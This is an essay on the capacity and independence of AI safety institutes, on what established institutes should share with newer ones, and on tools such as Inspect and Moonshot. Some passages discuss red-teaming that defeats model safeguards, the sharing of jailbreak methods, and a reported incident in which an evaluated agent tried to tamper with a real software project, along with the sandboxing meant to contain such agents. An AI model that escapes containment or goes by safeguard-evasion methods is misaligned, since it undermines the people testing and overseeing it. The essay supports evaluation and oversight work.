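- Independence. Can the evaluators choose what to test, run it, publish it and continue without anyone else's approval?

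Power over testing has two components. Design authority is control over what to test and how, and infrastructure authority is control over the computers, data, money and model access. An institute has only limited design authority if it writes ten questions for a test but another institute decides what counts as a safe answer.

Adan and colleagues treat infrastructure as the evaluator's own if no provider can withdraw it at will during the funded period. Infrastructure funded by a foundation grant therefore qualifies, while free cloud credits from a company give only partial control. The two kinds of authority combine to give four arrangements.

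| Arrangement | Controls the design? | Controls the infrastructure? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | No, or partly | No | Kenya's institute in the joint exercises |
| Dependent innovation | Yes | No | AfroBench, a test of language models in 64 African languages |
| Constrained independence | Yes | Yes, or partly | Lelapa AI, a South African developer |
| Execution without design | No | Yes | The EU AI Office in the third joint exercise |

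Kenyan staff are credited co-authors of both reports, so "extractive" is a harsh word for Kenya's case. It better fits a study from Barcelona, for which hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans of 120 pregnancies. Researchers in Spain designed the study, trained the model and did the analysis, while ten African co-authors received credit for collecting images. The work needed only one consumer-grade graphics card, so the price of hardware did not keep the hospitals out of the analysis.

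Lelapa AI had much more control because it built, tested and owned its small language model. But it paid for the eight high-end processors it used with Microsoft credits, which Microsoft could withdraw. The EU AI Office, by contrast, ran hacking tests in the third joint exercise but has no recorded part in designing them.

These evaluators need different kinds of help. Guaranteed computing time would solve most of AfroBench's problem, but it would do much less for an institute whose partners still choose which harms to test for and write the scoring rules.

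### Twelve African projects

Adan and colleagues searched for public records of African AI evaluations between November 2022 and December 2025. They found more than 200 candidate sources, examined 47 closely and kept 12 projects. Ten of these tested models or benchmarks, and the other two assessed existing work without running any models. Three researchers coded every case separately, then discussed their disagreements until they agreed.

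Eight of the projects had an African evaluator and ran models. Two were joint exercises involving Kenya's institute, which had no documented independence in the first and minimal independence in the second. Another four, Lelapa AI and three benchmarks from the African research community Masakhane, controlled their design but not all of their infrastructure, and were rated partly independent. The remaining two, Sunbird AI and SAfriSenti, were the only ones that controlled both and the only ones rated highly independent.

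Sunbird, in Uganda, studied how much recorded speech a model needs to learn to transcribe Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu. The Hewlett Foundation gave a grant for the processors but had no say in the study's design. SAfriSenti, a project at South African universities, collected more than 115,000 tweets in five languages to test how well models recognise positive and negative feelings. It had no dedicated funding and used university computers, some paid cloud services and volunteers.

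AfroBench is far more ambitious. Masakhane's researchers combined 22 datasets covering 15 kinds of task, and tested more African languages together than anyone had before. They published their work freely and keep a public leaderboard. But they relied on temporary credits from Google and OpenAI, so they may be unable to test the next generation of models. They also adapted many tasks from English, which makes it hard to tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a poor adaptation.

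Working independently at Sunbird's scale costs little. According to a Brookings essay, $1,000 a month buys about two hours a day on an older Nvidia A100 processor, or roughly $17 an hour. At that price, the 20 or so hours Sunbird used would cost around $330. However, Sunbird trained the models it tested, and the SAfriSenti team adapted existing ones. An AI safety institute mostly wants to test other people's models, and the companies that own the most capable ones control access to them. The two projects are therefore weak evidence that an institute could be as independent in its own work.

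Adan and colleagues concede that infrastructure and independence are linked partly by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. They think the cases also show that design authority alone never gave more than partial independence. But their coding rules nearly guarantee this result too. They rate a project as "partial" if it controls design and publication but depends on infrastructure that somebody can withdraw, and as "high" only if it also controls the running of the test.

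Some of the coding is also debatable. Free credits count as partial control for Lelapa but as no control for AfroBench, and Sunbird's grant counts as its own although the foundation decides whether to renew it. With so few cases, all chosen because they left a public record, the study can't measure how much infrastructure matters. It does show that the problem is common among the projects it found, since only two of the eight evaluations had both kinds of control and all twelve projects ran on temporary resources.

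### Who ran the models in the joint exercises

The African projects might simply reflect a shortage of money. To check this, Adan and colleagues recorded the role of every Network member in the three joint exercises published by October 2026. This gave 29 records rather than 30, because the United States missed the third exercise. Seven of them list no role, because the report on the first exercise names only its three leaders.

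| Institute | Pilot (November 2024) | Second exercise (February 2025) | Third exercise (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led, ran models | Led, ran models | Led, ran models |
| United Kingdom | Led, ran models | Led, ran models | Led, ran models |
| United States | Led, ran models | Advised on analysis | Absent |
| Japan | No record | Helped to lead, ran models | Translated, graded |
| Australia | No record | Ran models | Ran models, added measures |
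| France | No record | Supplied a hacking test, graded | Wrote tasks, ran models |
| South Korea | No record | Translated, graded | Ran models, graded |
| EU AI Office | No record | Advised on analysis | Ran models |
| Canada | No record | Translated, graded | Translated, graded |
| Kenya | No record | Graded | Wrote tasks, translated, graded |

The institutes that led each exercise also ran its models. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the pilot in November 2024. In the second exercise, in February 2025, Singapore ran the language tests and wrote the grading guide, while Britain ran the hacking tests. Japan helped lead the language part, translated one set of questions into ten languages and ran its own tests in Japanese. Australia independently ran the same tests in Mandarin, according to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua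 and colleagues, 2026).

More institutes ran models in the third exercise, in July 2025. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of private information, and Britain led those on hacking, which the EU AI Office and Australia also ran. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how France tried a different prompt for the judge model and South Korea tried models of different sizes.

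National income alone can't explain who runs the models. Canada is a rich country, but there is no record of its staff running one. They translated questions, graded answers, wrote the analyses for Cantonese and Farsi, and helped analyse the hacking tests. In the third exercise, Canada had less say over design than Kenya did.

Canada may have preferred this role. The reports don't show whether an institute asked to run models and was refused, or was happy to leave the job to Singapore. Japan's case makes choice seem more plausible. Its institute led part of the second exercise but only translated, graded and analysed in the third, and it is unlikely to have lost the ability to run tests in five months. The reports may also describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's.

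South Korea's role grew over time. Its staff translated and graded in the second exercise and ran their own variations in the third. In June 2026 the Korean and Singaporean institutes, contributing equally, published another test of whether agents leak information during 12 routine office and web tasks. According to *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the idea came from a problem that Network members had noticed in the third exercise. A participant can evidently become a full partner within about 16 months, at least if it has the staff and computers to run models.

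### Kenya, from grading answers to writing tests

Kenya's institute began with language work. In the second exercise, its staff graded models' answers in Swahili and wrote the analysis. They caught mistakes that a developer in London or San Francisco could easily miss. Vij and colleagues report that one answer began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't"), but the judge model marked it as not a refusal.

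By the third exercise, Kenyan staff were writing tests. They contributed ten of the 156 tasks in each language, all on fraud, including phishing and impersonation, and built the simulated tools that agents needed to attempt them. France's was the only other non-leading institute to contribute tasks. The Kenyans also translated tasks, graded answers and helped to analyse the hacking tests. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own software and scored them under its own rules. Four institutes helped with design without leading, and Kenya's is the only one with no record of running a model.

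Control over scoring mattered because the judge models disagreed with human graders most often in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. In the report by Seah and colleagues, the Kenyan team recommended investing in fluent Swahili-speaking graders and adapting judge models to the language, but it had no judge model of its own to adapt. Adan and colleagues say that the people best placed to notice the poor scoring had the least control over the tools, though they don't claim that this division of work caused the poor scoring.

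Judge models sometimes do well in Swahili. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which used a different task, a judge model comparing English and Swahili answers agreed with a native speaker 95% of the time. But it missed the harsher tone of the word *utoto*, "childishness". The study had only one human grader, so it doesn't show how closely two Swahili speakers would have agreed, but finding the error took a Swahili speaker.

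Adan and colleagues found no documented right for Kenya to repeat either exercise. Kenya may not need permission to repeat the second, because Vij and colleagues tested two models that anyone can download and made the questions and measures public through Singapore's free Moonshot software. Kenya is more likely to lack computers and engineers. An A100 processor costs 75% of Kenya's GDP per person, according to Brookings. Most individual researchers can't afford that, but a government should be able to.

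It isn't clear how firmly established the Kenyan institute is. Adan and colleagues credit it with a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but not its own computers. In July, however, the Kenyan newspaper The Star (2026) reported a government plan that said a Kenya AI Safety Institute "will also be created" to assess high-risk systems before wide use. The government may intend to give the existing team a firmer legal basis. In September the national AI policy was still a draft awaiting public consultation, according to The Standard's *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities*.

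Kenya has meanwhile turned to a company, Anthropic. They signed a declaration on 22 September 2026 that covers AI safety and evaluation, but announced no money, computing power, tools or timetable, according to *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* (Whitehead, 2026). KBC's *Kenya, Anthropic advance responsible AI collaboration* reports that one aim is to strengthen Kenya's capacity to take part in evaluation.

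If model access follows, Kenya could run more tests but would depend on a company whose products it might need to criticise. More than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) four days before the declaration. They want outside evaluators who work within AI companies to keep full editorial control and do no other significant business with those companies. A government institute that accepts a developer's help would do well to insist on the same editorial control.

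### What Adan and colleagues would change

More access on the same terms wouldn't satisfy Adan and colleagues. They set out five conditions for joint exercises and access programmes:

- Each participant leads at least one category of harm or group of tasks, including the scoring.
- Each participant receives model access and computing power directly.
- The terms of access are in writing and last for several years.
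- The tasks reflect risks in the participants' own countries, and somebody checks the judge models in every language.
- Participants may publish separately and keep using the data and tools they helped to build.

Kenya's role in the third exercise did not fully meet any of these. Adan and colleagues also want governments and international bodies to fund lasting institutions in Africa that have their own computers and the authority to decide what they test, because a project's staff and knowledge tend to disperse when its grant ends.

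Some of these changes would take almost no effort. Before its next exercise, the Network could state in writing that participants may reuse the data and publish separately. Letting each participant set its own scoring is harder, because the results would no longer be comparable across languages. One solution would be to score everything twice, once under common rules and once under the local institute's.

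### Whether it is worth the cost

Giving every country a permanent testing team may cost more than it is worth. Five evaluators in each of Africa's 54 countries would total 270 people, probably more than the whole staff of the UK institute. If each team ran its own hacking tests, most would repeat one another's work. The money might also do more good elsewhere in a small country's budget.

Specialists are also scarce. Dias notes that access to closed models alone can cost thousands of dollars and that preparing an evaluation can take months. Dias recommends that developing countries choose methods they can afford and pool their resources. The Centre for Communication Governance's *Exploring AISIs for the Global South* warns that the experience of existing institutes may not transfer fully to countries with less money.

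Some researchers are already trying to manage without national institutes. In February 2026, research groups from Asia, Africa and Latin America launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which plans to build multilingual tests and evaluate AI tools for health workers. One founder, Urvashi Aneja, said that many countries were unlikely to have their own institutes soon. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras said that several such networks were starting at once and asked them to coordinate, according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026).

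A country can also write a test and let someone else run it. In July 2026 the American standards agency NIST opened a programme that lets outsiders submit questions in their own field and see how leading models perform on them. It starts with quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. Brookings suggests a similar arrangement with developers, in which African researchers would specialise in neglected kinds of testing and offer their expertise in return for model access. Both options cost much less than a permanent team. But NIST or the developer could end the arrangement, and NIST also sets the measures and scoring.

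Adan and colleagues regard collaboration as necessary and want it to build independent capacity rather than replace it. The objection about cost is strong against a full institute in every country, but they don't ask for one. A few engineers and language experts could rerun part of a partner's test on a downloadable model and write their own tests for local languages and public services. They would have little reason to repeat every hacking test. They would be most useful on questions that foreign institutes are unlikely to ask, such as whether a hospital's chatbot understands a patient who describes an emergency in Kikuyu.

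## The case for keeping some knowledge within a few institutes

An institute could start running its own hacking tests soonest if an established one shared all its test questions, its methods for getting past a model's refusals, and its results on unreleased models. Some of this material could do harm if it spread further. Thurnherr wants the British and American institutes to share a good deal early, but would still keep part of it from the Network. Adan and colleagues took a similar view in their 2024 proposal for membership tiers.

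### What could go wrong

Companies might stop showing institutes their unreleased models. Thurnherr argues that if an institute shares a company's secrets, the company may tell it less, and an institute without legal powers may not know what to ask for. Adan and colleagues add that the Network's members have different powers. A developer might willingly show its results to the British institute but not to the EU AI Office, which can enforce a law against it. If the developer then stopped sharing them with the British institute, newer institutes would lose too, because there would be no British findings to share.

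Developers already attach conditions to what they share with governments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the policy of one company that aims to tell governments about a dangerous model, "subject to adequate confidentiality and security measures". It is hard to know how often companies hold something back because they fear that an institute will pass it on. Anthropic didn't share the latest version of its Mythos model with the British institute and gave no explanation, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Companies may welcome some kinds of sharing, though. OpenAI and Anthropic have both objected that the British and American institutes test in different ways, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*.

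Each new recipient also makes a leak more likely. If each institute independently had a 2% chance of leaking a file in a given year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak would be about 4% with two institutes and 18% with ten. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, recounts reports that a private chat group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. About 40 companies had permission to use the model. David Lindner, a security executive, said that thousands of people probably had access as a result, making a leak almost inevitable. But the group reportedly got in partly because one member worked for one of Anthropic's own contractors, so the case is better evidence that models are hard to protect at all than that adding recipients raises the risk.

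Tests for dangerous capabilities are also risky to share, because a tester has to draw out a capability to measure it, and a criminal may be able to use the same method. Thurnherr notes that leaked results could also help attackers by showing them which approaches are promising. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats some research on assessing dangerous capabilities as a mutual interest, but says that methods for eliciting more of these capabilities could be sensitive to share. A test may also contain a government's secrets. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a study of how AI might attack a country's digital infrastructure, which could require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure.

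Even harmless test questions lose their value once models have learned the answers in training, and replacing a good test can take a long time. The British institute spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, its hardest hacking test, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. A leak before the first use could have wasted that work. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has since solved the test in just over five hours, so a leak would now do less damage to its value for measuring the strongest models.

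### Thurnherr's screen

Thurnherr proposes a simple procedure for deciding what the British and American institutes should share with the Network. They first ask whether sharing a piece of information would build capacity, increase trust, bring agreement closer or do some other good. If so, they ask two questions about the risk:

- Is it proprietary or otherwise sensitive?
- If it leaked, could it advance research into AI capabilities or threaten national security?

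Each answer can be no, unclear or yes, which gives nine combinations.

| | Leak would do no such harm | Unclear | Leak could do such harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Not proprietary or sensitive** | Share with the Network | Decide case by case | Don't share with the Network for now |
| **Unclear** | Decide case by case | Decide case by case | Don't share with the Network for now |
| **Proprietary or sensitive** | Don't share with the Network for now | Don't share with the Network for now | Don't share with the Network for now |

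So information goes to the whole Network only if both answers are no. If either answer is yes, an institute might still share the information with a trusted ally. Thurnherr sorts 14 kinds of information into the three resulting classes.

| Class | Contents |
|---|---|
| "No Brainers": share by default | Lessons on building an institute, including its strategy and research agenda; evaluation standards; risk management standards; evaluation software; definitions of AI incidents |
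| "Gray Area": decide case by case | Preliminary safety and evaluation research; risk estimates and capability forecasts; detailed evaluation methods; results from before a model's release, shared afterwards; results from tests after release |
| "High Trust": keep from the Network for now | Reports of cyber incidents at AI companies; results from before a model's release, shared before it; access to unreleased models; model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), private datasets and other company secrets |

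### Three items through the screen

Suppose an established institute has tested whether an unreleased model can break into small businesses' websites. A newer institute asks for the general software that ran the test, the detailed method that got the model to attempt the break-ins, and the results.

The risks are small enough that the institute can share its software with everyone. The institute wrote the software itself, and the code contains no company secrets or hazardous questions. Bucknall, Thurnherr and their colleagues considered the harder case of cooperation between rivals such as the United States and China, and thought that even there, Inspect and Moonshot probably wouldn't expose sensitive information. They concede that research software can also help people build more capable AI, but so much of it already exists that a little more may hardly matter.

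It is harder to decide whether to share the method. If the institute devised it without using anything confidential from the developer, the answer to the first question is no. But the method makes a model better at attacking websites, so the answer to the second is yes, and the institute shouldn't give it to the Network. This conclusion is stricter than Thurnherr's own list, which puts detailed evaluation methods in the Gray Area. They probably differ because "detailed evaluation methods" is too broad a category. It includes both ways of eliciting dangerous behaviour and, for example, a detailed procedure for testing arithmetic. Thurnherr says later work should split all the categories into smaller ones.

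Until the developer releases the model, the results are the developer's business, so the answer to the first question is yes, which makes the second irrelevant. After the release, Thurnherr moves the same results into the Gray Area. The developer may still object to publishing details, but it has less to lose.

The screen is quick to use, but it doesn't account for the size of the risk or how much good the information would do. A single yes decides the matter, so an institute that urgently needs the method to protect its country's hospitals gets the same answer as one that is merely curious. The established institute's government decides everything in the Gray Area according to its domestic priorities, which may not include a newer institute's needs. The screen also doesn't account for test questions entering training data. A set of questions about medieval history would pass easily, even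 though sharing it makes it more likely that somebody will publish it by mistake.

### Canada's case for openness with exceptions

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's 2026 paper on what evaluators should share recommends that they publish as much as possible and justify what they leave out, which is the opposite starting point from Thurnherr's screen. Under the paper's recommendations, evaluators should at least state the purpose of a test, its method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the results and any conflict of interest. The UK AI Security Institute summarises the paper as a case for maximum transparency.

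The Canadian paper makes three exceptions to sharing: test sets that contain dangerous information, findings about how to defeat a model's safeguards, and questions that could enter training data. For each, it suggests something evaluators can still share.

For a dangerous test set, institutes can describe how they made and checked the questions, and perhaps publish invented examples. They may give the real questions to a few carefully vetted recipients who need them. They can securely send methods for defeating safeguards to the developer, so that it can fix the problem, or to government bodies such as the Network's members. To protect a harmless test, they can publish some of the questions and keep the rest secret. If a model does much better on the published questions than on the secret ones, the published ones were probably in its training data.

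Evaluators still disagree about how many test questions to keep secret, and the paper doesn't give a number. It warns that developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training, so keeping only a few secret won't help much. It also suggests that the Network's members are well placed to look after secret test sets. A newer institute could keep test sets for its own languages without access to anyone's unreleased model.

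Canada and Thurnherr agree on most of the easy cases but differ over sharing methods for defeating safeguards. Under Thurnherr's screen, a method that would clearly help attackers would not be shared with the Network, while Canada names the Network's members as possible recipients. This is because Thurnherr sorts information and treats the Network as a single recipient, while Canada divides audiences into the public, trusted bodies and developers, and would give each a different amount of detail.

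Canada's approach is more useful to a newer institute, provided that others trust that institute. But the paper gives no test of trustworthiness, and Network membership is a poor substitute for one because members' security varies. The paper also barely covers company secrets and unreleased models, which make up most of Thurnherr's strictest class, so the openness it proposes applies mainly to material that an evaluator is free to share.

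### Waiting for release, or sharing a summary

The simplest compromise is for an institute to wait until the developer releases the model before sharing its results. This may delay other institutes very little. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that the British institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Even if it had sent its results to the whole Network on the day it finished, the other members would have received them only a few days earlier.

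Those days can matter, because a newer institute that waits can't warn its government before the public gets the model. It also can't fully check the results later. Charnock and colleagues explain that the commercial version's safeguards can hide what the model is able to do, and that limits on use may prevent testers from running enough attempts. Some models also stay restricted, so a rule of sharing after release wouldn't help with them. According to The Indian Express, the British institute wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1.

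An institute can share a summary sooner and with less risk than a detailed evaluation. By January 2026, the British institute had published detailed evaluations of only two models but given combined results for 22 unnamed ones, according to Raconteur. Testers made 1.8 million attempts to break the models' safeguards and found more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, with every model proving vulnerable.

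A newer institute can learn from this that it shouldn't rely on any developer's safeguards. But if its health ministry is choosing between two of the 22 models, the institute can't say which is safer. It also can't check the testing for mistakes or learn to do the tests itself. Canada's suggestion of describing how a test was made would help the newer institute judge the quality of the work, but the institute still couldn't run the test.

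### Sharing with allies, or with anyone secure enough

Two governments that trust each other can share far more than a summary. Adan and colleagues thought that methods for testing national security risks might be best kept among institutes whose countries already share intelligence. Britain and Canada plan something similar. According to the Cabinet Office, when they renewed their partnership in October 2026, they promised regular exchanges on evaluation methods and said they would use Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting. Six of the Network's ten members are outside the Five Eyes, which consists of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States.

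Bilateral sharing can also reach countries outside the Network. In November, Britain and Norway agreed to explore closer cooperation between the British institute and AI Norway, including the exchange of good practice in testing (Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*). But a newer institute without such partners can't get the material at all, however competent it is. Separate agreements also take time to negotiate. Ten members would need 45 agreements to cover every pair, and a small institute would have to negotiate nine of them.

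Allies can also change their minds. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back models from British testers because it wanted to be sure the systems were secure before partners received them, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), Politico reported the request on 24 September, and the Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed it. Britain's access was in doubt for over two weeks, and an institute that depends on Britain for the same information faces at least as much risk.

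Admitting institutes based on their security would be fairer than admitting them based on their country's intelligence alliances, because an institute can improve its security more easily than its country can join an alliance. It would also reduce the risk of leaks more directly than limiting the number of institutes. Suppose nine institutes each have a 1% chance of leaking in a year and a tenth has a 10% chance. The chance of at least one leak is about 18%, and excluding the tenth institute cuts it to about 9%.

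Charnock and colleagues, discussing how companies can give outside testers more access, describe measures from other industries that such a standard might include: temporary accounts, records of who opened which file, staff vetting and supervised reading rooms. They think that such measures can probably control the risk of leaks, and that wider access would make testers less likely to miss a dangerous capability. But the measures take staff time, and an institute with 30 people has little to spare.

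The standard would also have to keep changing. After the July 2026 test in which an agent tried to tamper with a real software project, the British institute paused its riskiest tests, and several of its teams worked with the national cyber security agency to tighten internet access and monitor tests as they run, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It could resume most testing by the start of October. The incident was about containing agents, but a newer institute that receives a dangerous test also has to keep secrets. It gets nothing sensitive until it meets the standard, and even then it can't make a developer agree to share.

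An established institute could instead keep the sensitive material on its own computers and let others use it remotely. Charnock and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for models, in which outside testers can examine a system without receiving a copy. Remote access would let a newer institute ask its own questions and see the answers before it had built a secure facility. But it would lose access if the host closed the connection, and it would have to trust the host not to look at questions it wanted to keep secret.

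## Whether shared tools shorten the path to a working evaluation

Even under Thurnherr's cautious screen, established institutes could share their general testing software with everyone. The UK institute had already done so on 10 May 2024, when it released Inspect free of charge. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, hoped other institutes would build on it, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024). The institute has since added a library of ready-made tests and a guide to the computer systems behind them, and the Network has published advice on running such tests. A newer institute can therefore skip a good deal of programming, but whether its government gets an answer much sooner depends on how much of the work was programming.

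### How Inspect runs a test

A test in UK AISI's *Inspect* has three main parts: the dataset, the solver and the scorer. The dataset is usually a table of questions and correct answers. The solver gets an answer from the model, either by asking once or by letting the model work as an agent over many turns. The scorer grades the answer.

UK AISI's *Tutorial* includes a simple hacking puzzle that uses all three. The model has to find a short piece of text, called a flag, somewhere on a Linux computer.

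1. Inspect reads one row of the dataset, which contains the instructions, the files for the puzzle and the correct flag. It starts a sandbox and copies the files into it.
2. It sends the model the instructions and a list of the tools it may use. Here there are two: one runs commands on the Linux computer and the other runs Python programs.
3. The model replies with a request, for example to list the files in a folder. Inspect itself runs outside the sandbox, so it passes the command in and sends the output back to the model.
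4. The model reads the output and makes another request, until it submits an answer. It gets three attempts, and a limit of 30 messages stops a confused model from running up a large bill.
5. The scorer checks whether the answer contains the flag.
6. Inspect saves a log, which testers can read in a browser or turn into a table for analysis.

The code for this test is a little over 20 lines long, not counting the part that loads the puzzles. To test another company's model, the tester changes one setting. Inspect can connect to more than 20 providers and run models on the institute's own computers.

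The drawback of this convenience is that a newcomer may accept default settings without noticing them. Inspect can use a judge model to grade answers that have no exact text to match, such as advice on storing passwords. Unless the tester picks a different judge, the model being tested grades its own answers. The tutorial explains this clearly and shows how to change it, but the test will run even if the tester keeps the default.

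### Inspect Evals and Moonshot

A newcomer often doesn't have to write even those 20 lines. The Inspect Evals collection contained more than 120 evaluations by May 2026, some with several parts. In *Announcing Inspect Evals* (2024), Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire, says that agent tests used to be slow and complicated to set up, but that a tester can start one from the collection with a single command.

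A fairly ordinary computer can run most of these tests. UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) recommends 100 gigabytes of free disk space. Most of the tests need only half a gigabyte of free memory, although a few need up to 32. The model being tested usually runs on its provider's computers, so a newer institute's main expense is the provider's fees.

The collection is useful even to an institute that writes its own tests. According to Arcadia Impact, which was running the collection in 2025, some organisations use it to check their equipment before a testing exercise. They run a familiar test on a new model, and if the score is implausible, they may have set something up wrongly. A new team with no past results of its own especially needs this check.

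Singapore's Moonshot is meant for somewhat different users than Inspect. The AI Verify Foundation, which develops it, intends it for compliance teams and owners of AI products as well as developers. IMDA, the government agency for media and digital technology, launched it three weeks after Inspect, according to Rahmat Lim's *Singapore launches generative AI testing toolkit Project Moonshot* (2024). It combines ready-made tests with tools for red teaming. Users can test a well-known provider's model by entering an access key, but to test their own chatbot they have to write a short piece of code that connects it to Moonshot.

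According to the AI Verify Foundation, a later version of Moonshot also guides users through IMDA's procedure for testing applications. An institute that wants to check a ministry's chatbot may therefore start faster with Moonshot, while Inspect is better suited to testing what an agent can do with a computer.

### The five layers of the Engineering Playbook

Inspect needs other systems around it to provide computers, track spending and keep agents in their sandboxes. UK AISI's Engineering Playbook, published in June 2026, explains how the institute does this and divides the systems into five layers. Every team that attempts serious evaluation has had to build such systems from scratch, according to *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*.

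- Evaluate. Without common software, two researchers may test the same model in ways that nobody can compare or repeat. This layer consists of Inspect and the tests written for it. A newcomer still needs a question, staff who can program in Python, and a new test if no existing one fits.
- Isolate. This layer provides sandboxes for code that nobody has checked. A newcomer must supply the machines, an engineer who understands security and a senior person who decides how much risk is acceptable.
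- Connect. When dozens of researchers use models from several companies, it is hard to know who spent what or who sent which request. This layer sits between the researchers and the companies, records the requests and controls costs. The newcomer needs its own contracts and has to pay the bills. A team of five could probably manage with a spreadsheet for a while.
- Run. Researchers need somewhere to work, with data, computing power and a way to turn a finished program into something colleagues can use. The Playbook describes such a platform, but the newcomer needs servers or a cloud account, people to look after them and approval under its own government's security rules.
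- Scale. The largest models that anyone can download are too big for an ordinary computer. This layer covers running them on a supercomputer, which the newcomer has to own or borrow.

The Isolate layer is the best documented. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes three kinds of sandbox. Docker Compose is the easiest to start with, Kubernetes can run more complex environments and adjust their number to demand, and Proxmox isolates high-risk tests more strongly by running them in virtual machines.

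A written protocol helps testers decide which tools the model may use, how well the sandbox protects its host computer, and what the model can reach over a network. These are separate decisions. Even a very strong sandbox doesn't protect outside systems if the tester connects it to the internet, as the UK institute was reminded in July 2026.

The Scale layer is the most demanding for a newcomer. Isambard's *Distributed vLLM Inference*, a tutorial for users of a British supercomputer, explains how to spread one model over several machines. It doesn't require knowledge of supercomputers, but it is meant for people who have already run AI models with vLLM. An institute without such people would have to train or hire them before it could make much use of borrowed computing time.

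UK AISI says that organisations can use the layers as a plan for "building their own AISI". This is a bit optimistic, because the Playbook links to code only where the institute has released it, and the most expensive items on the list are people and computers. But newcomers can adopt the layers separately. Those that test commercial models through their providers can skip the Scale layer, and those that only ask models questions and grade the answers can put off most of the Isolate layer.

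### What the Network's guidance covers

The Playbook is mainly about engineering. The Network's July 2026 guidance covers the decisions testers make, and NAAIMES wrote it partly for organisations new to testing. Suppose a health ministry wants to know which of two models answers questions about medicines more accurately.

The testers first write down why they are testing and what they mean by accuracy. A model may know the right doses but miss dangerous drug combinations, so they should score the two abilities separately. They should also ask which mistakes matter most to the ministry. The guidance gives the example of hiring software, where an employer may care more about finding strong candidates or filtering out weak ones. For the ministry, missing a dangerous combination is probably worse than giving an unnecessary warning.

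Next they look through existing tests and read some of the questions instead of relying on the titles. It also helps to know how pharmacists score, because a score of 80% could be excellent or alarming.

Then they design the protocol, the full procedure for the test. They must grade both models' answers the same way, but they don't always have to give both models the same instructions. If the ministry will use one fixed set of instructions, they should give both models that set. If the ministry wants to know the best each model can do, they should find instructions that suit each one.

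That search is part of elicitation and can change the result a great deal. UK AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as using 5 to 20 times more computing power in training. NAAIMES warns that its recommended split of the questions is only a rule of thumb, and that a very large test needs a smaller share for tuning. Testers should record how much reasoning they allowed and whether the model's safeguards were on. Even with randomness set to zero, a model may answer the same question differently the next time.

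For the run itself, the guidance recommends labelling each version of the test and each set of logs so that nobody mistakes a trial run for the final result.

If an early score differs a lot from the developer's published one, evaluators should find out why. They should also sort failures by type. A careless scorer gives the same mark to a model that doesn't know the dose, one that refuses to discuss it and one that gives it in the wrong format, but only the first lacks the knowledge.

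### What the guidance leaves out

The guidance suits the medicines question because the ministry can probably use an existing test with automatic grading. NAAIMES excludes several other kinds of test:

- tests of agents, although it says that much of the advice applies to them too
- red teaming and other tests of safeguards
- tests that need an expert to judge specialised work
- tests of how a model tends to behave, as opposed to what it is able to do
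- studies of how much a model helps people with a task, compared with, for example, an internet search
- open-world evaluations, a new field that it leaves to other researchers

It would help much less with the earlier question about hacking small businesses' websites, because it also leaves out building tests and interpreting results. That test needs an agent and probably some new websites to attack, and somebody has to decide what a 30% success rate means for real businesses. Many of the questions that led governments to set up institutes are like this one.

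NAAIMES also says it is still unclear whether running a reduced version of a test to save computing power counts as good practice. A rich institute can avoid the problem by running the full version, but a newer one has to decide for itself how much it can cut before the result stops being useful.

### Evidence that the tools save time

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests advanced models for dangerous behaviour, has given the most detailed account of switching to Inspect. It had already tested models on tens of thousands of items with its own software, but in November 2024, after a three-month trial, it decided to build all its new tests in Inspect. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains that Inspect could handle Apollo's existing work and had extra features, and that its developers responded quickly, sometimes adding a feature by the morning after Apollo asked for it. Apollo had also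 found it painful to convert its tests into software that its partners used.

UK AISI's Playbook announcement quotes Apollo on features that would have taken it "months to build". The quote makes the saving sound more certain than it was, because Apollo was predicting what Inspect would add later. The prediction was partly right, since one of Apollo's two examples, secure sandboxes for agents, arrived in August 2025 as part of the sandboxing toolkit. But Apollo didn't measure the time saved.

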